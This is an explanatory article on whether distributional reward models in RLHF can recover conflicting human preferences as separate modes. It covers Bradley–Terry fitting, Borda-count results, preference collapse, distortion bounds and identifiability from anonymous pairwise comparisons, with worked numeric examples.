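# Can conflicting human preferences be recovered as separate modes of a learned reward distribution?

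## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what a mode would mean

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its scores to train a language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An ordinary reward model returns one number per response. Some newer ones return a reward distribution, which is a probability distribution over the scores the response might receive. Several researchers who build them believe that where people disagree, the distribution will have separate peaks, called modes, that correspond to the conflicting preferences. If they are right, which depends on how these models learn, a developer could use ordinary feedback data to learn what groups people fall into without recording who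 gave which answer.

### From comparisons to a score

Most of the training data are pairwise comparisons. A person, usually called an annotator, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developer takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. Something then has to connect that number to people's choices, and the usual connection, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

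$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that A wins 82% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. (This will matter later: the absolute height of a score means nothing in a model that has seen only comparisons.)

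Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the annotator chose A, the loss in the example is 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70, and repeated training steps on that choice move the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. When many people compare the same pair, the average loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed share. If 70 out of 100 choose A, the best gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 50 out of 100 choose A, the best gap is zero, which is also the gap for two responses that nobody can tell apart.

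Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This alone would push the language model towards whatever odd text happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. At the optimum of this objective, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score. With β at 0.5, the 1.5-point advantage of A over B multiplies the odds of A against B by e³, or roughly twenty, so a modest difference in score can produce a large difference in behaviour.

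RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, doesn't need a learned model of human preferences. Reward models matter most for questions without checkable answers, which are often the ones people disagree about.

### The claim

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) contains the clearest statement of how conflicting preferences could appear as modes. Suppose some people find a response appropriate and others find it inappropriate. A reward model with a single output will tend to predict a score in between, which describes neither group's view. Dorka's model instead predicts the score at each of nineteen percentiles, which together outline a distribution. According to the abstract, this model can accommodate conflicting preferences "as distinct modes in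 the distribution".

That sentence has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the output can have more than one peak, and sometimes does. On the strong reading, the peaks are the conflicting preferences, so someone who looks at them learns what the opposing sides want. Dorka's conclusion is more cautious than the abstract. Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations of the same response to future work, and notes that preference datasets traditionally carry majority-vote labels. So in 2024 the strong reading was a hope about what such a model could do with suitable data.

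*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls human preference "inherently multimodal", which a footnote defines as having several peaks. It criticises earlier designs, including Dorka's, for committing to a fixed form of output. Its own model generates scores by a process borrowed from image generation, which leaves the shape of the distribution open. The model again estimates a distribution for one prompt and one response at a time.

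### One response at a time, or one group at a time

"A distribution over rewards" can mean two different things, and these models provide one while the strong reading of the claim requires the other.

The first object is a separate distribution of scores for each response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) interprets this distribution in terms of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a human judgement but is not given to the reward model. The obvious example is the annotator's identity, but the day of the week or the instructions the annotator was following would also count. A response's score varies with the hidden context, and the paper's models estimate the resulting spread.

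The second object is a distribution over whole reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a small collection of weighted reward functions. Each function scores every response to every prompt, so it represents one coherent outlook. The collection should match people in aggregate, so if 30% of annotators prefer A to B, the functions that rank A above B should together carry 30% of the weight. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a distribution over reward functions, and includes the extreme case where one function is the exact negative of the other. Although each function is definite on its own, averaging them with equal weight gives zero reward everywhere.

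A distribution over reward functions can be used to find the distribution of scores for any response, by looking up the score that each function gives the response and plotting the scores with their weights. The reverse is not possible, as a small example shows.

Take two preference groups, meaning sets of people who rank responses alike across many prompts and differently from other people, and let each be half of the population. One prompt asks whether a city should close its centre to cars, and the response argues that it should. Another asks whether doctors may help dying patients to end their lives, and the response argues that they may. On a scale from 0 to 4, half of the population gives the first response a 4 and half gives it a 1. The second response gets the same split. At least two populations fit that description:

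| | Score for the car-ban response | Score for the assisted-dying response |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1, group A | 4 | 4 |
| Population 1, group B | 1 | 1 |
| Population 2, group A | 4 | 1 |
| Population 2, group B | 1 | 4 |

Even a perfect reward model of the first kind gives the same output for both populations, with two peaks on each response, at 1 and at 4. We cannot tell from that output whether the same people are behind the upper peaks on cars and on assisted dying. But a developer who wanted to offer one assistant to each group would have to build quite different assistants in the two cases.

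The problem grows quickly with the number of contested prompts. Say each one has two peaks, and group A is the group at the upper peak on the first prompt. Group A could be at either peak on each of the other prompts, so n contested prompts allow 2^(n−1) ways to join the peaks into two groups. That is 512 ways for ten prompts and more than half a million for twenty.

Peaks of unequal size can be matched across prompts if exactly two groups exist and they divide in the same way on every question. If 70% of people sit at one peak on each of two prompts, for example, the two large peaks then belong to one group and the two small peaks to the other. Without that assumption, the share of people who belong to both large peaks could be anything from 40% to 70%, and the two distributions would look the same across that range. The assumption is also unsafe. Halpern and colleagues point out that preferences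 shift with context and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They do not try to reconstruct the true groups, since many different populations produce the same anonymous comparisons.

The missing link causes difficulty even within a single prompt. Suppose half of the annotators are generous and give response A a 3 and response B a 2, while the other half are strict and give A a 1 and B a 0. Each response's scores have two peaks, but everyone prefers A, so by the definition above there is only one preference group. The model of Siththaranjan and colleagues calculates the chance that A beats B by drawing a score for each independently. Even with the correct distributions, a quarter of the draws would pair the strict annotators' 1 for A with the generous annotators' 2 for B. The model would therefore predict that B wins 25% of the time, though nobody prefers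 B.

### Where spread comes from

So far every peak has come from people with settled opinions. Scores also spread out for other reasons, and you can't tell from the distribution alone which reason applies.

One source of uncertainty is limited data. A reward model is trained on a finite number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to everything else, so models trained in slightly different ways will give different scores to an unfamiliar response. *RewardUQ* (2026) deals with this kind of uncertainty and puts upper and lower bounds around each score. Limited data can produce separate peaks even without human disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with ten reward models that score one suspect response, eight of them high and two low. The resulting distribution has two modes, both of which reflect differences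 between trained networks. More data of the right kind should make them merge. Confusingly, Hahami and colleagues write their distribution as p(r | x, y), the probability of a reward r given prompt x and response y, and Wang and colleagues use the same notation for a distribution meant to describe people. Siththaranjan and colleagues say explicitly that their distribution does not represent uncertainty from limited data, and that it need not shrink to a point even with an infinite amount.

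Another source is random error by one person. Someone who compares the same two responses on Monday and on Thursday may choose differently because they are tired or because the responses are close. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much each annotator's answers in a dataset called PluriHarms vary within a theme with how much they would vary at random. Most annotators are more consistent than chance, but the degree of inconsistency varies continuously across them, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. This gives reason to doubt that a developer could eliminate most of the error by removing a few careless annotators.

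The remaining source is persistent disagreement, which survives when each person is asked again. It is the only one of these sources that could reveal a preference group. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives each person a score for a given pair of responses, from −1 if they would always choose B to +1 if they would always choose A, with 0 if they choose each equally often. Persistent disagreement is the variance of that score across people, which differs from the variance of the recorded choices. If half the population always picks A and half always picks B, persistent disagreement is 1, its maximum. If everyone picks at random, it is 0. The comparisons come out 50/50 in both cases, and also when nobody has a preference but the form has no option for "neither".

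Statisticians often distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the thing being studied and cannot. Dorka says that the quantile model deals with aleatoric uncertainty. This excludes uncertainty due to limited data, but it includes both random error and persistent disagreement. A distribution can therefore represent aleatoric uncertainty accurately without showing whether different people disagree or the same people judge inconsistently.

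Persistent disagreement on one prompt also doesn't show that there are groups of people who share preferences across prompts. People may be firmly divided over both cars and assisted dying, yet someone's view on one may be unrelated to their view on the other.

### Groups without peaks

Even if two real groups exist and the data are plentiful, the scores may not form two peaks. Scores vary within each group, partly through random error, and the two spreads can overlap enough to form a single peak.

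An equal mixture of two normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks if and only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. This result goes back to 1904, and *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof. A normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its centre and upward further out. If the centres are more than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint between them lies on the upward-bending part of both curves, so their sum has a valley there and a peak on either side. If they are closer, both curves bend downward at the midpoint, and the sum has a single peak there.

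Schilling and colleagues show that the combined distribution of men's and women's heights has one peak, although it is the textbook example of a distribution with two. In American survey data on people in their twenties, men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. These averages are 5.2 inches apart, but for most ordinary proportions of men and women, they would have to be about 6.1 inches apart to produce two peaks. A wide difference in average height was therefore not enough to produce separate peaks, even for two groups whose membership was already known.

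When one group is smaller than the other, their centres must be further apart to produce two peaks. With equal standard deviations, a 60/40 split requires a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations, and a 70/30 split about 2.7. Even then, the dip between the peaks may be too shallow to notice. In an equal mixture, a dip of about a third requires a separation of roughly three standard deviations. Suppose responses are rated from 0 to 4, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8. If we treat the scores as normally distributed, two equal groups show two peaks only if their averages differ by more than 1.6 points, and a 30% minority must differ from the majority by about 2.2 points, more than half the scale. A smaller difference can still matter a great deal to the people in these groups, but a plot of the scores will show only one wide peak.

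A sample from a single group can also show two peaks, particularly if the sample is small. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 male college students standing in rows by height, and the rows form two distinct peaks.

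## What happens when conflicting preferences are fitted with one score

An ordinary reward model gives each response one number, so conflicting preferences affect that number but cannot appear as separate peaks. With only two responses, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the log of the odds in the votes. With three or more, people who disagree will often produce vote shares that no set of scores can reproduce. The fitted scores are then a compromise, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved which one.

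### Fitted scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count is an old voting rule in which a candidate earns one point from a voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. Applied to responses, it is the average chance of beating an alternative:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here p(a,b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, with p(a,a) set to 1/2, and m is the number of responses. The theorem is that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks responses by their Borda counts. This holds given unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any response any score.

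The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, moving a single score slightly up or down makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response a, this gives

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets every response once, and the right side is the number it really gets. The fit therefore matches each response's total wins, though it may get individual match-ups wrong. The left side is also the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with more total wins must have a higher score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, because the loss sometimes has no minimum. The argument still works.)

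One of their examples shows how odd the outcome can be. Response A is worth 10 units to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Response B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and response C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so B gets the top score, helped by the fact that nobody ranks it last. The fitted scores come to roughly 1.03, 1.17 and 0, which imply these vote shares:

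| Comparison | Real share for the first response | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 46% |
| A against C | 60% | 74% |
| B against C | 90% | 76% |

The model gets each response's total right (A's two shares add up to 120% in both columns) but predicts the wrong winner between A and B.

The example that motivates the paper has only two options. A company runs a chatbot that helps students apply to college, and asks its customers which replies they find more useful. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 unit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average effect of showing it is

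$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

But mentioning the grant wins only 20% of the votes, so its score is 1.39 below the alternative's. With the penalty strength β at 0.5, as in the earlier example, training the language model on these scores divides the odds of mentioning the grant by 16. This spares the well-off majority a small nuisance, but some students never learn how they could afford college.

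The votes don't record that the minority gains 10 units. If it gained only 3, every vote would be the same, but the average effect would be −0.2 and the company would be right to drop the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also show that intensity is lost because a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across people's individual rankings, and someone who loves a response can only put it at the top of their list. Asking people to rate each response separately, on a scale they all use in the same way, would avoid this because an ordinary regression on the ratings converges to the average.

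### A test with two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the consequences on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared two replies from an assistant. For some conversations, annotators were told to choose the more helpful and honest reply, and for others the less harmful one. When a reward model is trained on all the comparisons together, its input doesn't include which instruction applied, so the instruction is hidden context.

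They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separately on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both. They then took 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to adversarial prompts, which are requests written to get a chatbot to do something it should refuse. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on the dataset's test conversations.

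| Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but it scored the harmful reply higher in about 47 of the 187 pairs, compared with 7 for the harmlessness model. A harmful reply that does what the user asked is usually more "helpful" than a refusal, and that helpfulness can outweigh the harm when both are combined in a single score. The distributional models in the same paper are meant to detect such conflicts.

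The researchers had to strengthen the conflict to get this result. In the original data, most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour and most helpfulness prompts were innocent requests, so a model could infer the instruction from the prompt and apply the right standard. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. The percentages apply to a dataset in which the objective can't be inferred from the prompt, but in real datasets it may often be possible to infer it. The two sides were also sets of instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about groups of people.

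The evidence in this line of work is thinner for groups of people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers, and fitted one simple reward model to their 971 comparisons. The model agreed with one group 56.2% of the time and with the other two 41.2% and 40.3%. The paper attributes the gap to majority dominance, but the groups were the same size, so group size doesn't obviously explain it. Overall agreement was 46.9%, which is worse than chance. It is hard to conclude much more than that one score served these raters badly.

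### From the score to the language model

When a reward model scores the majority's answer only slightly higher, the small gap shows that preferences were closely split. Training a language model on that score can erase this information. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A language model that only maximises the score gives the 51% answer every time. They call the extreme loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

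The KL penalty, which keeps the language model near its starting point, softens this but can still distort the split, depending on the penalty's weight, β, and on the starting model. Suppose people split 70/30 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. With β at 1, the trained model also splits 70/30. With β at 0.1, the odds become (7/3)¹⁰ to 1, and the minority's answer appears about once in 4,800 responses. If the starting model instead gave the majority's answer nine times as often as the minority's, the minority's answer would appear in under 5% of responses even with β at 1. As Xiao and colleagues stress, this part of the distortion remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

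They looked for the effect in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they sampled two responses to a prompt, the starting model usually assigned one an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the optimal language model gives responses in the proportions that the reward model implies. Applying this term to every response made OPT-1.3B write gibberish, so they applied it only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The gap between the language model's proportions and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

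Those figures measure agreement with the reward model, which may already have merged several groups' preferences into one ranking. They also compare the probabilities of whole texts, and a long text is less probable than a short one whatever opinion it expresses. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance they found. A lower figure therefore doesn't show that a minority sees its view more often. Matching the proportions also isn't always what people need. A college chatbot that did so would mention the grant in 20% of conversations, regardless of who was asking.

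A single score can also favour a compromise that few people want much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call this "mediocrity promotion". They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and prove that it also follows the Borda count. In their example, three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths:

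| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. This compromise gains most when people with conflicting preferences choose consistently. If everyone always picks the summary they value more, medium wins 67% of the time. If each person instead follows the Bradley–Terry model with these values, it beats each alternative only 50.3% of the time.

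The winner can also depend on which responses the developer includes in the dataset. A response's Borda count depends on how often it beats the alternatives there, so adding copies of a weak alternative helps whichever response beats it most often. Shirali and colleagues estimated the possible size of this effect using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. These figures are only a rough guide because survey answers are not chatbot responses and the values come from an assumed model of choice. However, the ranking would still depend on how responses are sampled even with unlimited data.

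### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the outcome of a training method can be for people on average. They define the method's distortion as the highest average utility that any permitted language model could provide, divided by the average utility that the method's model provides, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

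In their setting, every utility lies between 0 and 1 and each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. The chance that someone prefers x to y is σ(s(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger s means more decisive choices. (The paper writes β for s, but here β is the strength of the KL penalty.) If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

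which is about 1.08 when s is 1 and about 5 when s is 10.

The reason is the same loss of intensity as in the college example. Take s = 10 and suppose that 9% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 91% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.02. Members of the minority pick the special response almost every time, while members of the majority are nearly indifferent and pick the other response 55% of the time. These tendencies cancel out, so every comparison between any two responses comes out at 50/50 and no method can identify the special response, yet its average utility is about five times that of any other.

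RLHF does worse than this unavoidable minimum. The table gives the growth rates for large s, with and without a limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point.

| Method | No limit on movement | KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about s and a multiple of s² | At least exponential in s |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Lower bound for any method, one comparison per person | About s/2 | About s/2 |

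Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a language model whose responses would not lose a head-to-head vote to those of any other permitted model. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee.

The exponential result comes from a population in which RLHF favours a minority over the majority. Almost everyone loves response C, likes A a little and gets nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. Most of the comparisons involve C, and both A and B nearly always lose to it. The minority's choices make B lose slightly less often than A, so B gets a higher score. If the starting model almost never writes C and the KL limit prevents it from learning to, training moves the model towards B, even though nearly everyone would be better off with A. A single score can therefore fail a majority as well as a minority, depending on which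 comparisons dominate the data. With some ways of choosing the pairs, the distortion has no upper limit for a given s.

These are worst cases from populations built to defeat a method, so they are weak evidence about typical losses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss using real ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other people's ratings to judge the result. When Nash learning chose one mix of coffees for everyone, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, far below the worst cases in the theory. A method that could serve different mixes to known groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, reduced this to 1.08. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12. Compared with random serving, learning one mix for everyone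 raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The study didn't test RLHF, and disagreements about coffee may be milder than disagreements about politics.

### Incentives to misreport

Everything so far assumes that annotators answer honestly. Annotators can change which response has the highest Borda count by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out reward models inherit. Suppose six of ten annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other four rank them B, A, C. With honest answers, A has a Borda count of 0.70 and B has 0.63. If the four claim to prefer C to A, A drops to 0.57 and B wins. The four can still answer honestly when comparing A with B, so a developer who checked that comparison would find nothing wrong.

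Methods designed for diverse preferences don't necessarily solve this. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two such methods are not strategyproof, meaning that a labeller can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. One maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare, and the other, max-min training, maximises the score of the worst-off group. With the first, a single strategic labeller can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that labeller, really cares about.

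A strategyproof method leaves labellers no incentive to lie, but with k labellers, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking a median across labellers, which leaves only a small incentive to lie under extra assumptions about the available policies and the data. These results concern what annotators could do. A paid contractor may not care enough to lie, but an organised group of users with access to a feedback button might.

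### The case for averaging

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a single score can rank responses by their average utility. It does so if the differences between individual people's utilities and the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each (and that distribution is not too unusual). When opinions are equally spread around every response's average, a response with a higher average is more likely than one with a lower average to be preferred to any given alternative. Normally distributed random error with the same spread for every response meets this condition, so a single score is a sensible way to deal with tired or careless annotators.

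Persistent disagreement tends to violate the assumption that residuals are independent and identically distributed. In the college example, the residuals for showing the grant information are −2.2 for most people and +8.8 for the rest, while those for leaving it out are all zero. Residuals are more spread out for contested responses than for bland ones. They also aren't independent if the same people like one set of contested responses and dislike another.

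Fitting one score to conflicting preferences doesn't always do much harm. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three invented types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B without data on which type had made each choice. The model still ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the true average reward. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this only to 93.9%. DPO did much worse, at 67.4% with the mixed labels and 71.7% with the agreed ones, so most of its errors weren't caused by the conflict in preferences.

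Aiming for the average can also be reasonable. A developer may need one policy for everyone, either because it doesn't know which type of user is asking or because it thinks a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for a single policy, a weighted sum of the types' rewards is essentially the only objective that comparisons can determine. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of each type's scores. Adding 5 to all of one type's scores raises every response's average by the same amount, so the response with the highest average stays the same. But it can change which type counts as worst off, and therefore the result of max-min training. This supports the average as a goal, though a model fitted to anonymous comparisons follows the Borda count instead. Shirali and colleagues add that the choice of goal is a social and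 political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues against aggregation on the grounds that no way of combining preferences is neutral, and that someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three. This seems right for matters of style, since giving one user short answers doesn't affect other users. It is less convincing for contested questions of fact or safety. Halpern and colleagues, who also want to preserve disagreement, warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers. They deliberately keep their collection of reward functions small, and prove that they can remove the functions furthest from the population's views with a limited loss of accuracy.

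The Borda count's insensitivity to intensity can be an advantage. Suppose a response raises the utility of 1% of users by 100 units each and lowers everyone else's by 1 unit. Its average effect is slightly positive, so a developer who maximised average utility would provide it against the wishes of 99% of users. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A reward model that follows the Borda count would leave the response out, for the same reason it leaves out the grant information. The comparisons show only that a minority wants something and the majority doesn't, so a developer needs other evidence to learn whether that minority is students who need financial aid or people with a dangerous obsession.

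## What anonymous comparisons can and cannot reveal

Many preference datasets consist of anonymous comparisons, so nothing in the data shows which choices came from the same person. A single score hides the conflicts in such data. A model with a richer output can recover them only if the comparisons contain the necessary information, and often they don't.

### Three populations with the same votes

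Suppose people compare three responses, A, B and C, two at a time. In the first population, half of the people rank them A, B, C from best to worst and the other half rank them C, B, A. In the second, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. In the third, nobody has a preference and everyone flips a coin each time. Every comparison splits 50/50 in all three populations.

A developer should treat these populations differently. In the first, B is the natural compromise because nobody ranks it last. In the second, the compromise is A, and in the third, any response will do. But an ordinary reward model gives all three responses equal scores in every population.

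A reward distribution doesn't solve the problem. Say that a response is worth 2 to someone who ranks it first, 1 to someone who ranks it second and 0 to someone who ranks it last, and that people without a preference value every response at 1. The correct distributions are then:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | Peaks at 0 and 2 | One peak at 1 | Peaks at 0 and 2 |
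| Second population | One peak at 1 | Peaks at 0 and 2 | Peaks at 0 and 2 |
| Third population | One peak at 1 | One peak at 1 | One peak at 1 |

The three populations produce the same comparisons, so a training method that uses only those comparisons cannot distinguish between the rows. If the trained model has two peaks for A and one for B, that pattern comes from the model's design or from randomness in training. It could still be correct, but the comparisons provide no evidence for it over the other rows.

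Two labels from each person are enough to separate the populations. The developer asks everyone to compare A with B and then B with C, and keeps each person's two answers together:

| | A over B, and B over C | A over B, and C over B | B over A, and B over C | B over A, and C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Second population | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Third population | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

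In the first population, people who choose A over B also choose B over C. In the second, people who choose A over B choose C over B, and in the third, the first answer doesn't help predict the second. If the developer discards the record of which answers came from the same person, only two 50/50 splits remain for each population.

Different mixes of rankings can produce the same vote shares, and with more responses there are many more ways for this to happen. Five responses have 120 possible rankings, so describing how common each ranking is takes 119 numbers (the last follows from the others). Comparing the responses two at a time gives only ten vote shares.

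### Opposite groups cancel out

Real reward models score responses to many prompts, but a conflict that is invisible on one prompt may stay invisible across thousands. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They describe each response by a list of features, which might include relevance, informativeness and style. A person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of these features, and people differ in their weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with weights w chooses the first of two responses with probability σ(w·d), where d is the first response's features minus the second's.

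Now let half of the population have weights w and the other half −w, so that whatever one group likes, the other dislikes equally. The share of people who choose the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(w\cdot d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-w\cdot d) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(w\cdot d) + \tfrac12\,\bigl(1-\sigma(w\cdot d)\bigr) = \tfrac12$$

The overall share choosing the first response is 50% for every pair of responses to every prompt, and for every w. If w·d is 0.1, the two groups choose the first response 52.5% and 47.5% of the time. If it is 4, they choose it 98% and 2% of the time. A billion anonymous comparisons from these people would look just like a billion from people with no preferences. The distribution of weights is therefore not identifiable, because different distributions predict exactly the same data.

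The cancellation doesn't require equal groups. Suppose 70% of people have weights w and 30% have −w. The share who choose the first response is then

$$0.7\,\sigma(w\cdot d) + 0.3\,\bigl(1-\sigma(w\cdot d)\bigr) = 0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(w\cdot d)$$

A population in which 40% have weights w and the other 60% choose at random gives the same formula. The minority cancels out an equal share of the majority, so together they look like people choosing at random. A developer could reasonably read these data as showing a mild consensus with no opposition, even though 30% of people hold the opposite view on everything.

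### When a conflict leaves a trace

Unlike the balanced population, the 70/30 population produces votes that no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce. If 70% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 30% rank them C, B, A, then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with 70% of the vote. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 70% share requires a score gap of about 0.85. The gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to 1.69, so the model predicts that A beats C with 84% of the vote rather than 70%.

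Shirali and colleagues use a product rule to prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't always represent a mixture of several. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the chances that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A always have the same product as the chances of the three opposite results. Here the products are different, with 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 for the first set and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 for the second.

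The general condition comes from Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, which starts from the data instead of assuming that scores exist. For each prompt and each pair of responses, anonymous comparisons determine the probability that one response beats the other. This collection of probabilities is all the information about preferences that the comparisons contain. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce it if and only if each response has a positive number h such that

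$$\frac{P(y \text{ beats } y')}{P(y' \text{ beats } y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair that people compared. In the example the odds are 7 to 3 for A against B and for B against C. The condition therefore requires odds of 49 to 9 for A against C, but the real odds are again 7 to 3.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, training still converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones in average KL divergence. The average weights each pair by how often people compared it. If people compare all three pairs in the example equally often, the closest model predicts shares of 64%, 64% and 76%.

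Other populations can produce exactly the same votes, so such a misfit is not enough to establish that preference groups exist. In one such population, 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the rest flip coins. In another, everyone agrees on the ranking A, B, C but presses the wrong button 30% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model does not fit this second population because, under the model, mistakes become rarer as the gap between two responses grows, while these people make mistakes at the same rate on every pair.

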